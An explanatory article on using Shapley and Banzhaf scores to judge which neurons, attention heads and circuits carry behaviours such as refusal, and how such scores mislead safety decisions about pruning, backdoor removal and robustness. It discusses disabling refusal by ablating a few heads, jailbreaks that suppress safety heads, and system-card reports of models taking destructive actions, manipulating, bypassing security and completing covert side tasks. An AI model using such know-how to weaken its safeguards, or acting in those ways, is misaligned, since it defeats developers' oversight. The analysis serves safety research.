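# Shapley and Banzhaf scores for neurons, attention heads and circuits, and where they mislead safety judgments

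## How are neurons and attention heads scored as players in a game?

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are formulas from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups of players can achieve together. Each formula uses what every possible group would achieve to calculate one number per player. Economists and political scientists first used them to divide profits and to measure the power of voters. Researchers have since applied them to neural networks, where the players are parts of the network and the achievement is something the network does, such as labelling images correctly or refusing a harmful request.

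### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. In image networks, a convolutional filter applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a filter for vertical edges responds to them anywhere.

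Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token that every layer updates. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, and many of them specialise. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes heads in the language model BERT that link verbs to their direct objects. It also describes "induction heads", which complete repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, these heads make the model more likely to predict B.

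*NEAT* (2025) writes the numbers for a token after a layer as the numbers before it, plus the output of the attention heads, plus the output of a block of neurons. The attention output is a sum with one term per head, and the neuron block's output is a weighted sum over its neurons. This makes it easy to switch off a single part by overwriting its term in the sum. However, the parts' effects on the network's behaviour don't simply add up, because later layers transform the total non-linearly.

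Researchers call this switching-off ablation. They substitute a replacement value for the missing output, either zero or the component's average output over some set of inputs. A component is any part that one can switch off separately, including a single connection (an edge) between two other parts. A circuit is a subset of components that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. *Mechanist* (2026) describes circuit discovery as a search for a small set of edges whose joint presence reproduces the behaviour. The usual example, which *HydraHead* (2026) recounts, is a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Those heads let the model continue "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna".

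### Turning the network into a game

A game needs a set of players and a rule that gives every group of them a number. Here the players are the network's components, such as neurons or attention heads. A coalition, S, is the set of components left on while the rest are ablated. The value function, v(S), is the network's measured behaviour in that state, for example its accuracy on a test set or the share of harmful requests it refuses.

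Game theorists usually assume that the empty coalition is worth zero. A network with a whole layer switched off may still get some answers right, so Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, subtracted the accuracy with no players on from the accuracy with coalition S on. They also pointed out that, unlike the payoffs in textbook games, accuracy can fall when a neuron is added, and the full network need not be the best coalition.

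Players can be much bigger or smaller than a neuron. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral-8x7B. Each expert is a large block of neurons that the model uses for only some tokens. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats three parts of a single attention head as players: the query and key, which together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value, which determines what the head copies. In this game, a player is "off" when it carries information from a contrasting prompt.

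The basic quantity in all such games is the marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that doesn't contain it:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

A component's marginal contribution is the change in behaviour when it is switched on and the other components stay as they are. Each component has one marginal contribution for every coalition of the others, and these can differ widely. Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ only in how they weight these contributions.

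The size of a neuron's weights is sometimes a decent proxy for its Shapley value, but one has to run the ablations to find out when. Dixit and colleagues compared the two in small networks that classify handwritten digits. With about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, and no penalty on large weights in training, they found almost no correlation. The correlation was high when training did penalise large weights.

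### Three ways to weight the contributions

The single-ablation effect uses one marginal contribution and ignores the others. It starts from the full network, N, and removes i alone:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The leave-one-out effect of a component is the change in the model's output when only that component is removed. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a safety version called Ships, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024. Ships measures how much a model's probability of refusing drops when one attention head is ablated, averaged over harmful prompts. It counts any rise in that probability as zero, so a head that suppresses refusal gets the same score as a head that does nothing.

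The Shapley value averages over orders. Start with every component off and switch them on one at a time in a random order, noting how much v changes when i comes on. The average of that change over all n! orders is the Shapley value of i:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since the components before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

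The Banzhaf value drops the orders and gives every coalition of the other components the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2023) describes the Banzhaf score of neuron i as its expected marginal contribution when a separate fair coin flip determines whether each of the other neurons stays on.

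The two averages have similar formulas, but in a large network they cover quite different states. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. When one head is scored, the Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size from 0 to 143, so each size gets 1/144 of the total. The Banzhaf value includes each other head by a coin flip, so almost always between 54 and 90 of them are on. Single ablation measures a head's effect only when all the other heads are on. That case gets 1/144 of the weight in the Shapley value and practically none in the Banzhaf value.

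Nobody computes either sum exactly for 144 heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions. Researchers instead sample coalitions or use gradient methods such as integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivities along a path from the replacement value to the actual one.

### A model that refuses when two of three heads are on

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever at least two of three attention heads, A, B and C, are on. Let v be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. For every coalition of the other two heads, the table lists A's marginal contribution and the weight each score gives that contribution.

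| Other heads on | v without A | v with A | Contribution of A | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Single-ablation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

Head A makes a difference only when exactly one other head is on. Its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Counting orders gives the same result, because the second head to come on turns refusal on, and A is second in two of the six orders. Its Banzhaf value is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Its single-ablation effect is 0, because B and C are enough to keep refusal on without it. The heads play identical roles, so B and C get the same scores.

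The full model refuses and the model with all three heads off doesn't, so the total to explain is 1. The Shapley values add up to that total, the Banzhaf values to 3/2, and the single-ablation effects to 0.

The errors can also be in the opposite direction. If the model needed all three heads to refuse, each head would again have a Shapley value of 1/3. But each Banzhaf value would be 1/4, for a sum of 3/4, and each single-ablation effect would be 1, for a sum of 3.

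Rescaling the Banzhaf values so that they add up can lower a head's score even when the head makes a difference in more coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) show this in *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, with an example that carries over to heads. If a model has four heads, of which the first three are all necessary for refusal and the fourth is idle, the first head has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a rescaled share of 1/3. If the model is changed so that any three of the four heads suffice, the first head's Banzhaf value rises to 3/8, but its rescaled share falls to 1/4.

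A small generalisation relates the three scores. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues replace the fair coin with a biased one, so that each other neuron stays on with probability p. In the two-of-three model, A's expected contribution is the chance that exactly one of the other two heads is on, which is 2p(1 − p). Setting p to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, 1/2. Setting p to 1 leaves everything else on and gives the single-ablation effect, 0. Averaging over all p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value, 1/3. These relationships hold in any game, so choosing a score means choosing how much of the rest of the network to turn off when measuring a component.

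### What the axioms guarantee

The Shapley value owes much of its standing to a theorem in Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, which shows that it is the only value satisfying a set of three axioms. Later writers usually split one of the axioms in two and list four.

1. A component that never changes v, whatever else is on, gets zero. A neuron whose output is always equal to its replacement value is an example.
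2. Interchangeable components get equal scores. If two heads do the same job, so that either could stand in for the other in every coalition, neither gets more credit for sitting in an earlier layer.
3. Scores add across metrics. If v is the average refusal rate over a thousand prompts, a head's score is the average of its scores on the single prompts. This doesn't help with a metric such as the worst result over those prompts, which isn't a sum or an average.
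4. Scores sum to the total, meaning the difference between v with everything on and v with everything off.

A head can score zero even though it affects v, so the converse of the zero rule is false. Suppose v is 1 if one or two of a network's three heads are on, and 0 if none or all of them are. The three Shapley values are equal by symmetry and must sum to zero, so each is zero. But removing any single head from the full network changes v from 0 to 1. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use this game in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such scores, to show that Banzhaf values can all be zero too.

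The sum rule holds for networks whatever v is. When components are switched on one at a time, the changes in v add up to v(N) − v(∅), because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. This total is the same in every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change it. Stier and colleagues doubted whether the axioms carry over to networks, since Shapley proved his theorem for games in which two separate groups are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values, and accuracy doesn't meet that condition. The sum rule, at least, doesn't depend on it.

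The single-ablation effect and the Banzhaf value satisfy the first three axioms but not the fourth. Naudot and colleagues add a test called quantitative counterfactuality, which requires a component's score to equal the change in v when that component is removed from the full set. The single-ablation effect passes by definition, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values fail. The Shapley value's four axioms are rules for dividing a total. They don't make it the correct measure of importance in general, though the word "axiom" can give that impression, and a person about to delete a component may have no total to divide.

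### From voters to lesions to networks

The idea behind the Banzhaf value is older than the Shapley value. In 1946 the British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, considering votes in the new United Nations, measured a voter's power by the chance that the vote would be decisive if everyone else voted at random. His work was forgotten, and Shapley's paper followed in 1953. A year later Shapley and Martin Shubik applied its formula to voting. Shapley's 1967 paper *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* described the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

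The American lawyer John Banzhaf came to the problem through court rulings on equal representation. His paper *Weighted voting doesn't work* (1965) reinvented Penrose's approach by counting the combinations of votes in which one legislator could change the result. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) calls these cases "swings" and describes the index as comparable but not equivalent to Shapley and Shubik's.

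The idea of scoring components instead of voters came from neuroscience. Researchers had long inferred what a brain region does from what a patient loses when it is damaged, but that inference can fail badly. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) cites the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly restores the vision that a first one destroyed, and concludes that, strictly speaking, one would have to examine every combination of intact and injured regions. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues, 2008) notes that geneticists face the same difficulty when they disable one gene at a time.

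*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) proposed using the Shapley value, in a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The players were brain regions or model neurons, and the intact ones formed the coalition. Studies of patients soon run short of data for this. Zavaglia and colleagues studied 148 people with strokes and divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 possible patterns of damage per side. They had only 77 cases for the left side and 72 for the right, so they trained a statistical model to fill in the missing scores.

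Artificial networks don't have that obstacle, because researchers can ablate any coalition and restore it afterwards. Florin Leon used Shapley values to prune networks for small problems until at most four hidden neurons remained, with test accuracy still above 90%. Stier and colleagues extended the approach to image and text classification in 2018. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied it to the 17,216 filters of a large image classifier. Claus Hilgetag, who co-authored the 2004 paper and the stroke study, also co-authored the work by Dixit and colleagues on Mixtral.

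Some Shapley scores don't involve ablation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes approximate Shapley values for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, but its value function is based on the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, or how varied they are. Although the arithmetic is similar, these scores don't measure what the model does without the head.

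### Sharing credit and predicting a change

Felsenthal and Machover argue that decades of confusion about voting power came from conflating a player's expected share of a fixed prize with the player's influence over the outcome. Most game theorists read the Shapley value as the first, while Penrose and Banzhaf wanted to measure the second. Felsenthal and Machover credit the sociologist James Coleman, who objected in 1971 that a legislature usually decides whether to act, not how to divide spoils among the winning side.

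With networks too, it is easy to confuse how much credit a component deserves for a behaviour with what will happen if we change that component. Assigning credit means dividing a total among the components, whereas the effect of a change in a particular network depends on which other components are on and on what the change is. The Banzhaf value doesn't determine that effect either, because it measures a component's influence in networks with about half their components off.

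Stier and colleagues give a three-player example in which players A and C have equal Shapley values of 1.5, out of a total of 5. Removing A from the full group lowers the total by 2, while removing C lowers it by 1. The Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values here, so they don't distinguish A from C either.

In the refusal example, crediting head A with a third of the refusal divides the total correctly, but it doesn't mean that deleting A will cut refusals by a third. Deleting A alone doesn't reduce them at all, and deleting B as well makes the model stop refusing.

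## Which safety decisions have rested on component scores?

So far, researchers have used component scores mainly to repair image classifiers and to shrink language models. Both uses change the network, so the gap between a component's score and the effect of changing that component matters directly. The gap also matters to people who only read the scores, because they may draw four conclusions about safety from them, and each is a prediction about an intervention.

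### Four judgments and the interventions behind them

If the scores measure each component's share in a dangerous behaviour, an obvious fix is to remove the top-scoring components. This works only if deleting the whole group at once eliminates the behaviour and an opponent can't restore it afterwards. Testing that requires deleting the group and then trying hard to bring the behaviour back, using prompts or attacks designed for the edited network.

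Low scores can also lead people to ignore or prune components. Pruning removes many components at once, so testing it means deleting them all together and measuring every behaviour that matters, not only the one that was scored. In the two-of-three model, all three heads have a single-ablation effect of zero, so pruning every head with zero effect would delete all three, and the model would stop refusing. An auditor who only ignores those heads does no damage, but never examines the components that produce the refusals.

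People may also use scores to judge whether a safeguard depends on few components or many. An attacker cares about the smallest group of components whose removal disables the safeguard, and the scores may not show how large that group is. For example, three heads have Shapley values of 1/3 each whether refusal needs any two of them or all three. An attacker has to knock out two heads in the first case but only one in the second.

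*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses ablation instead of Shapley values to test how much models' safety behaviour depends on a few heads. It chooses which heads to ablate using the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's activations that goes with refusing. A small subset of heads carried much of the safety behaviour, and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) often worked by bypassing or suppressing them. Further training spread the behaviour over more heads, according to the same ablation test. The evidence that the safeguard was fragile is stronger than the evidence that training fixed it. Finding one small group of heads that disables a safeguard proves it is fragile, but failing to find one after training doesn't prove it is robust, because choosing heads in a different way might still reveal such a group.

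Low scores for every component do not establish the boldest conclusion drawn from them, that a model has no mechanism for some behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Scores depend on the inputs used to measure v. If the behaviour never occurs on those inputs, whichever components are on, then v is constant and every score is exactly zero, though the model might still do it on other inputs. Testing the claim requires searching for inputs, or changes to the model's activations, that make the behaviour appear, and a failed search supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough.

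### Breaking and repairing image classifiers

The practice of repairing networks by score goes back largely to Ghorbani and Zou. They first checked whether high scores pick out filters that a network needs. They worked mainly with Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and used accuracy as the value function. They switched a filter off by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, and didn't retrain the network afterwards.

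Deleting the ten filters with the highest estimated Shapley values, out of 17,216, cut test accuracy from 74% to 38%. Deleting 20 cut it to 8%, and deleting 30 reduced it to chance. Deleting 20 random filters made no difference. Ranking filters instead by neuron conductance, a score related to integrated gradients, required twice as many deletions to do similar damage.

These are real interventions on whole groups, and they show that the scores identified filters the network needs. They don't show that the other filters are idle. Ghorbani and Zou came closer to testing that with a smaller network that classifies faces. They trained a second version while randomly switching filters off, which encourages redundancy. Its scores were closer to zero, and it still worked after losing almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, although deleting the 30 highest-scoring filters still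 ruined its performance.

They could also remove one ability and leave the rest. To do this, they used the network's accuracy on a single class as the value function and set aside the filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. Deleting the top 40 remaining filters badly damaged recognition of the scored class (zebras, carousels, police vans or dumbbells), while overall accuracy held up. For carousels, 20 deletions brought accuracy on the class down to 8%, compared with 40% when the filters were selected by conductance. Someone hoping to delete a dangerous capability would want this kind of result, but the network wasn't retrained, so the experiment doesn't show how easily the ability would come back.

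The first repair addressed bias in the face classifier, a SqueezeNet with 2,976 filters that labelled celebrity photographs as male or female with 98.0% accuracy. On a benchmark with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, its accuracy on Black women was only 54.7%. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on this benchmark as the value function and deleted the filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and the benchmark average rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, with a small loss on the celebrity photographs. When they used conductance to choose the filters instead, they deleted 105 and the benchmark average reached only 88.7%.

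The gain is large for an edit that needs no retraining, but it was measured on the benchmark that supplied the scores, so it could be smaller on other photographs. The edited network still misclassified nearly one Black woman in five. The experiment supports the claim that the network does better on this benchmark without the deleted filters, which is narrower than Ghorbani and Zou's description of them as "culprits".

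The second repair targeted adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image through changes too slight for people to notice. The attacker tried to make the network assign each image to a randomly chosen class. The value function was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images, so a high score meant that a filter helped the attacker more than it helped ordinary classification. Deleting the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. Choosing filters by conductance instead took 20 deletions to give the same protection and left clean accuracy at 53.2%.

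Ghorbani and Zou say themselves that this isn't an effective defence against an attacker with full access to the edited network, who can design a new attack for it. To see why this matters so much, write s(S, a) for the success rate of attack a when coalition S is on, and a₀ for the attack built against the original network. The scores came from

$$v(S) = s(S, a_0) - \text{accuracy}(S)$$

If R is the set of 16 deleted filters, the experiment showed that s(N \ R, a₀) is about 0.001. For the network to be repaired, this quantity would have to be small:

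$$\max_a \; s(N \setminus R,\, a)$$

The attack a₀ is tailored to N, and there is no reason to expect it to be the best attack on the edited network N \ R. An attacker can run the same procedure on the edited network and find new pixel changes that don't rely on the missing filters. More accurate scores wouldn't help, because they would still be scores for a₀.

So the result is good evidence about only one kind of attacker. Ghorbani and Zou also tried attacks made on networks with other architectures, and the deletions lowered the success rate of those attacks by 37% on average. That is some protection against an attacker who can't see the edited network, but far less than the fall to 0.1% suggests.

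### Deleting backdoors

A backdoor is a better target for deletion. The attacker tampers with training so that the network behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Because the attacker chooses the trigger in advance, it is reasonable to test a repair with that trigger.

Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, proposed a defence called ShapPruning for someone who has the network but only one clean image per class. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method first reconstructs one. For each class c, it searches for a pattern T and a mask M, which determines where and how strongly the pattern covers a clean image a, that minimise

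$$\text{CE}\bigl(y_c,\; f((1-M)\odot a + M \odot T)\bigr) + \lambda\,|M|_1$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network f puts the altered image in class c. The second penalises large triggers. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the attacker's class, so the defender treats a class that needs an unusually small trigger as the target.

The defender then adds the reconstructed trigger to the clean images, uses the attack's success rate as the value function, and estimates each neuron's Shapley value by sampling. Finally, the defender deletes the top neurons and briefly fine-tunes the network on the clean images. Guan and colleagues tried this against five kinds of attack. The table shows results for one setting of each, in per cent. The last column shows results when the defender had the true trigger.

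| Attack and trigger | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Success after, true trigger known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, coloured square | CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.05 | 85.63 | 99.57 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Trojan, optimised patch | traffic signs | 97.08 | 96.03 | 92.06 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Physical Key, a pair of glasses | faces | 98.39 | 95.94 | 100.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
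| Input-Aware, a different trigger per image | handwritten digits | 99.41 | 99.29 | 99.37 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| WaNet, slight warping | traffic signs | 98.21 | 97.54 | 98.10 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

Guan and colleagues had to delete about 1% of the neurons to remove the backdoor. Fine Pruning, an older method that chooses neurons by how active they are, deleted about 25%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it left accuracy at 35.39% and attack success at 10.19%. The figures in the table include the effect of the fine-tuning, but Guan and colleagues also tracked attack success during the deletions and saw the backdoor disappear then.

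The reconstructed triggers differed visibly from the real ones in shape and colour, but the last column suggests that this mattered little. Finding no trigger at all is a much more serious problem, because the attack's success rate then can't serve as the value function and there are no scores to rank. If a network has two backdoors, pruning could leave the one whose trigger the search missed. ShapPruning therefore provides good evidence for deleting a backdoor that has already been found, but it doesn't show that a network is free of backdoors.

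Two of the same researchers later avoided the reconstruction by using images that arrive with the attacker's trigger already in them. In *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023), the defender has a batch of 100 unlabelled images from real use, of which about 10 contain the trigger. A detector picks out a handful of suspicious images, which are used to compute the value function. To protect accuracy, the method deletes only neurons that score high for the attack and low for ordinary classification. It needs no fine-tuning.

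Across seven attacks on a network trained on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 88.18% to 2.32%, and accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67%. When the researchers replaced the detected images with randomly chosen ones, attack success fell only to 65.23%, and accuracy dropped to 83.73%. On a second architecture, average attack success likewise stayed high, at 65.59%, when one of their two detectors did no better than chance. The scoring method was the same each time, but the results depended on whether the images used in the value function contained the trigger.

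### Using scores to choose what to adjust

Components that a score picks out can be adjusted instead of deleted. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank neurons with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values that works backwards through a network. An optimiser then tries many small changes to the chosen neurons' weights and keeps those that reduce the flaw without hurting accuracy. The researchers applied this method to backdoors, adversarial attacks and unfair predictions.

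In control runs, the optimiser adjusted random neurons or the lowest-scoring ones instead. In one backdoor experiment, adjusting the top-scoring neurons cut attack success by 99.1%, compared with 0.5% for random neurons and 0.1% for the lowest-scoring. The contrast was weaker for racial unfairness in a network that predicts income, where adjusting the top neurons reduced unfairness by 90.8% and adjusting random ones reduced it by 36.4%. High scores are therefore a good guide to where an adjustment will work, but adjusting other neurons can sometimes work too.

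To find the suspicious neurons in a backdoored network, Sun and colleagues compared their scores with scores in the clean network from before the attack. Someone who downloads a compromised model doesn't have the clean one, and anyone who did could use it instead of repairing the compromised one. For adversarial attacks, they generated a set of attack images, used some for the repair and tested on the rest. As in 2020, this doesn't rule out that a new attack designed for the repaired network could succeed. They leave language models to future work and name the computation needed to estimate Shapley values as the main limitation.

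### Language models: pruning and probing

Researchers often use Shapley-style scores on language models to save computation. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) and *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) score whole layers, and *SHAPE* (2026) scores the experts in models built like Mixtral. The layer scores use a value function based on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sample of text better. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* proposes pruning the attention heads with the lowest entropy-based scores.

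None of these value functions measures safety. A head that only helps the model refuse harmful requests would hardly affect predictions of ordinary text, so its perplexity score would be close to zero. An engineer could prune it, see no change in perplexity, and release a smaller model that refuses fewer harmful requests. Low scores of this kind justify pruning only if someone retests refusals afterwards.

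Redundancy adds to the risk, since a head may look dispensable only because another head can replace it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 finding that 70–90% of the heads in BERT can be removed with little loss. It also describes a study of a 48-head model in which ablating any one of 17 heads substantially reduced performance. The researchers then removed the heads with the smallest effects, re-scoring the rest after each removal in case some had started to compensate for the missing ones. Re-scoring would keep the two-of-three model working, because after the first deletion each of the two remaining heads has a single-ablation effect of 1.

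Attempts to fix a language model's behaviour with such scores are rarer. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) mentions a method called Shapley Head Pruning, which removes language-specific heads to reduce interference between languages. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) is closer to the image repairs. It describes an attempt to remove stereotypes from GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta.

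D'Souza trained a probe, a separate small classifier, to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of the model's attention heads. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. The Shapley values measured how much each head, and then each neuron within the top heads, contributed to that accuracy. They measured this well, since removing about 5% of the neurons, in order of score, reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

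D'Souza then set the high-scoring neurons to zero in the language models themselves, which barely reduced their bias toward stereotypes. D'Souza tested how often each model gave a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its opposite, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate fell from 55.97% to 55.85% for GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% for Llama.

D'Souza attributes the result to redundancy. Many other neurons carry the same information, and a classifier could already detect the stereotypes with 73% accuracy from GPT-2's word representations, before any layer had processed them. That may well be right, but the choice of value function is enough to explain the result by itself, because the scores measured what the probe relies on and GPT-2 doesn't use the probe to generate text.

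*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly chooses heads by their importance to a classifier that predicts whether the model's output is correct. It then switches off up to 800 of them in the model itself and compares the effect with switching off the same number of random heads. Such a comparison is necessary whenever the scores come from a separate classifier.

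### What developers rely on

As of December 2026, no AI developer is known to have published a safety decision that rests on Shapley or Banzhaf scores for a model's components. This covers system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers may use such scores in work they don't publish. The computation required could be one reason no such decision has been published. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* puts the exact calculation for a model with 32 layers at 32 × 2³² evaluations, or about 137 billion, and models have far more attention heads and neurons than layers.

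Developers do study their models' internals, though. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 cites interpretability analyses as evidence that Claude Mythos 5 is aware, while carrying out some of its reckless actions, that they are transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside reader's notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the methods in more detail. One method uses features, which are directions in the model's activations that often have a readable meaning. Anthropic found episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security by flagging training transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. In another method, called steering, researchers add a direction to the activations and observe what the model does. Destructive actions became more common when the added direction was associated with positive emotion and rarer when it was associated with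 negative emotion.

Neither flagging nor steering divides credit among components. Researchers use flagging to choose which transcripts to read. Steering is an intervention, so it gives direct evidence about the effect of the change researchers made, but not about what deleting a head would do.

Showing that a model lacks some mechanism is as hard with these methods as with Shapley values, and Anthropic words its findings accordingly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or long-horizon strategic deception. This is the result of a search and does not show that the model is incapable of either. The same summary ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

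## Why can an exactly computed score mislead about removing a component?

A Shapley or Banzhaf value can mislead about the effect of removing a component, even when it is computed exactly over every coalition. The smallest example has two attention heads, A and B. As before, v is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request and 0 if it complies. The table compares a model that refuses when either head is on with a model that refuses only when both are on.

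| | Either head suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A when B is off | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of A when B is on | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 1 |

With two heads, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a head's contribution with and without the other head, so every head scores 1/2 in both models. Yet deleting head A changes nothing in the model where either head is enough for refusal, and it ends the refusals in the model that needs both. More computation wouldn't help, because the scores are already correct and the two models have the same average.

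Both arrangements occur in real language models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They treated edges as the components. They call the edges into a node an OR gate if any one of them can activate it, an AND gate if it needs all of them, and an ADDER gate if their effects add up.

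To sort the edges, Chen and colleagues ran two searches. One started from a normal prompt and corrupted edges, and the other started from a corrupted prompt and restored them. Edges that mattered only when corrupted went into the AND group, edges that mattered only when restored went into the OR group, and edges that mattered in both searches went into the ADDER group. They then removed one or two random edges from each gate and measured how much the model's predictions changed. At AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. At OR gates, removing one edge did very little. At ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

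The small effect at OR gates partly follows from the sorting method, which already used interventions on edges. But the edges into OR gates also came almost entirely from components that earlier research had assigned the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. This fits the idea that inputs to an OR gate back each other up and inputs to an AND gate work together. It is unclear how common each kind is, since one search method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges and another found far more ADDER edges.

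### One curve behind three scores

The biased coin flips that related the three scores in the earlier refusal example also explain the two-head problem. Let m(t) be component i's expected marginal contribution when every other component stays on, independently, with probability t. A particular coalition S of the others then comes up with probability t^|S| (1 − t)^(n−1−|S|), so

$$m_i(t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{\,n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

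This formula comes from a construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972, the multilinear extension. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use it to estimate Shapley values. Owen gave each player j its own probability x_j of taking part and defined f(x) as the expected value of v:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl[\prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1-x_j)\Bigr]\, v(S)$$

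Each x_i appears only to the first power, so the slope of f with respect to x_i is the value of f with i certainly on minus its value with i certainly off. This difference is i's expected marginal contribution. Setting all the probabilities to t gives m(t).

All three scores can be read off this curve:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 m_i(t)\,dt, \qquad \beta_i = m_i(1/2), \qquad v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = m_i(1)$$

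The Shapley value is the integral of m(t) from 0 to 1. If each component turns on at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, the components turn on in a random order. When i turns on at time t, each of the others is already on with probability t, so i's expected contribution is m(t). Averaging over t therefore averages i's contribution over all orders. The formula gives the same result, since the integral of t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) from 0 to 1 is s!(n−s−1)!/n!, the Shapley weight of a coalition of size s. The Banzhaf value is the height of the curve at t = 1/2. *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) presents it as the slope of f at the point where every probability is one half.

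The Shapley value is the area under the curve, and the effect of removing one component is the curve's height at its right-hand end. Curves with the same area can end at different heights, so two components can have the same Shapley value but different removal effects.

Suppose k heads are redundant, so any one of them is enough for refusal. A head then adds 1 if the k − 1 others are all off, and 0 otherwise. Each is off with probability 1 − t, so m(t) = (1 − t)^(k−1). If the model instead needs all k heads, a head adds 1 only when the k − 1 others are all on, so m(t) = t^(k−1). The area under either curve is 1/k, and the height at t = 1/2 is 1/2^(k−1).

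| k | Arrangement | m(t) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Single ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any one suffices | 1 − t | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
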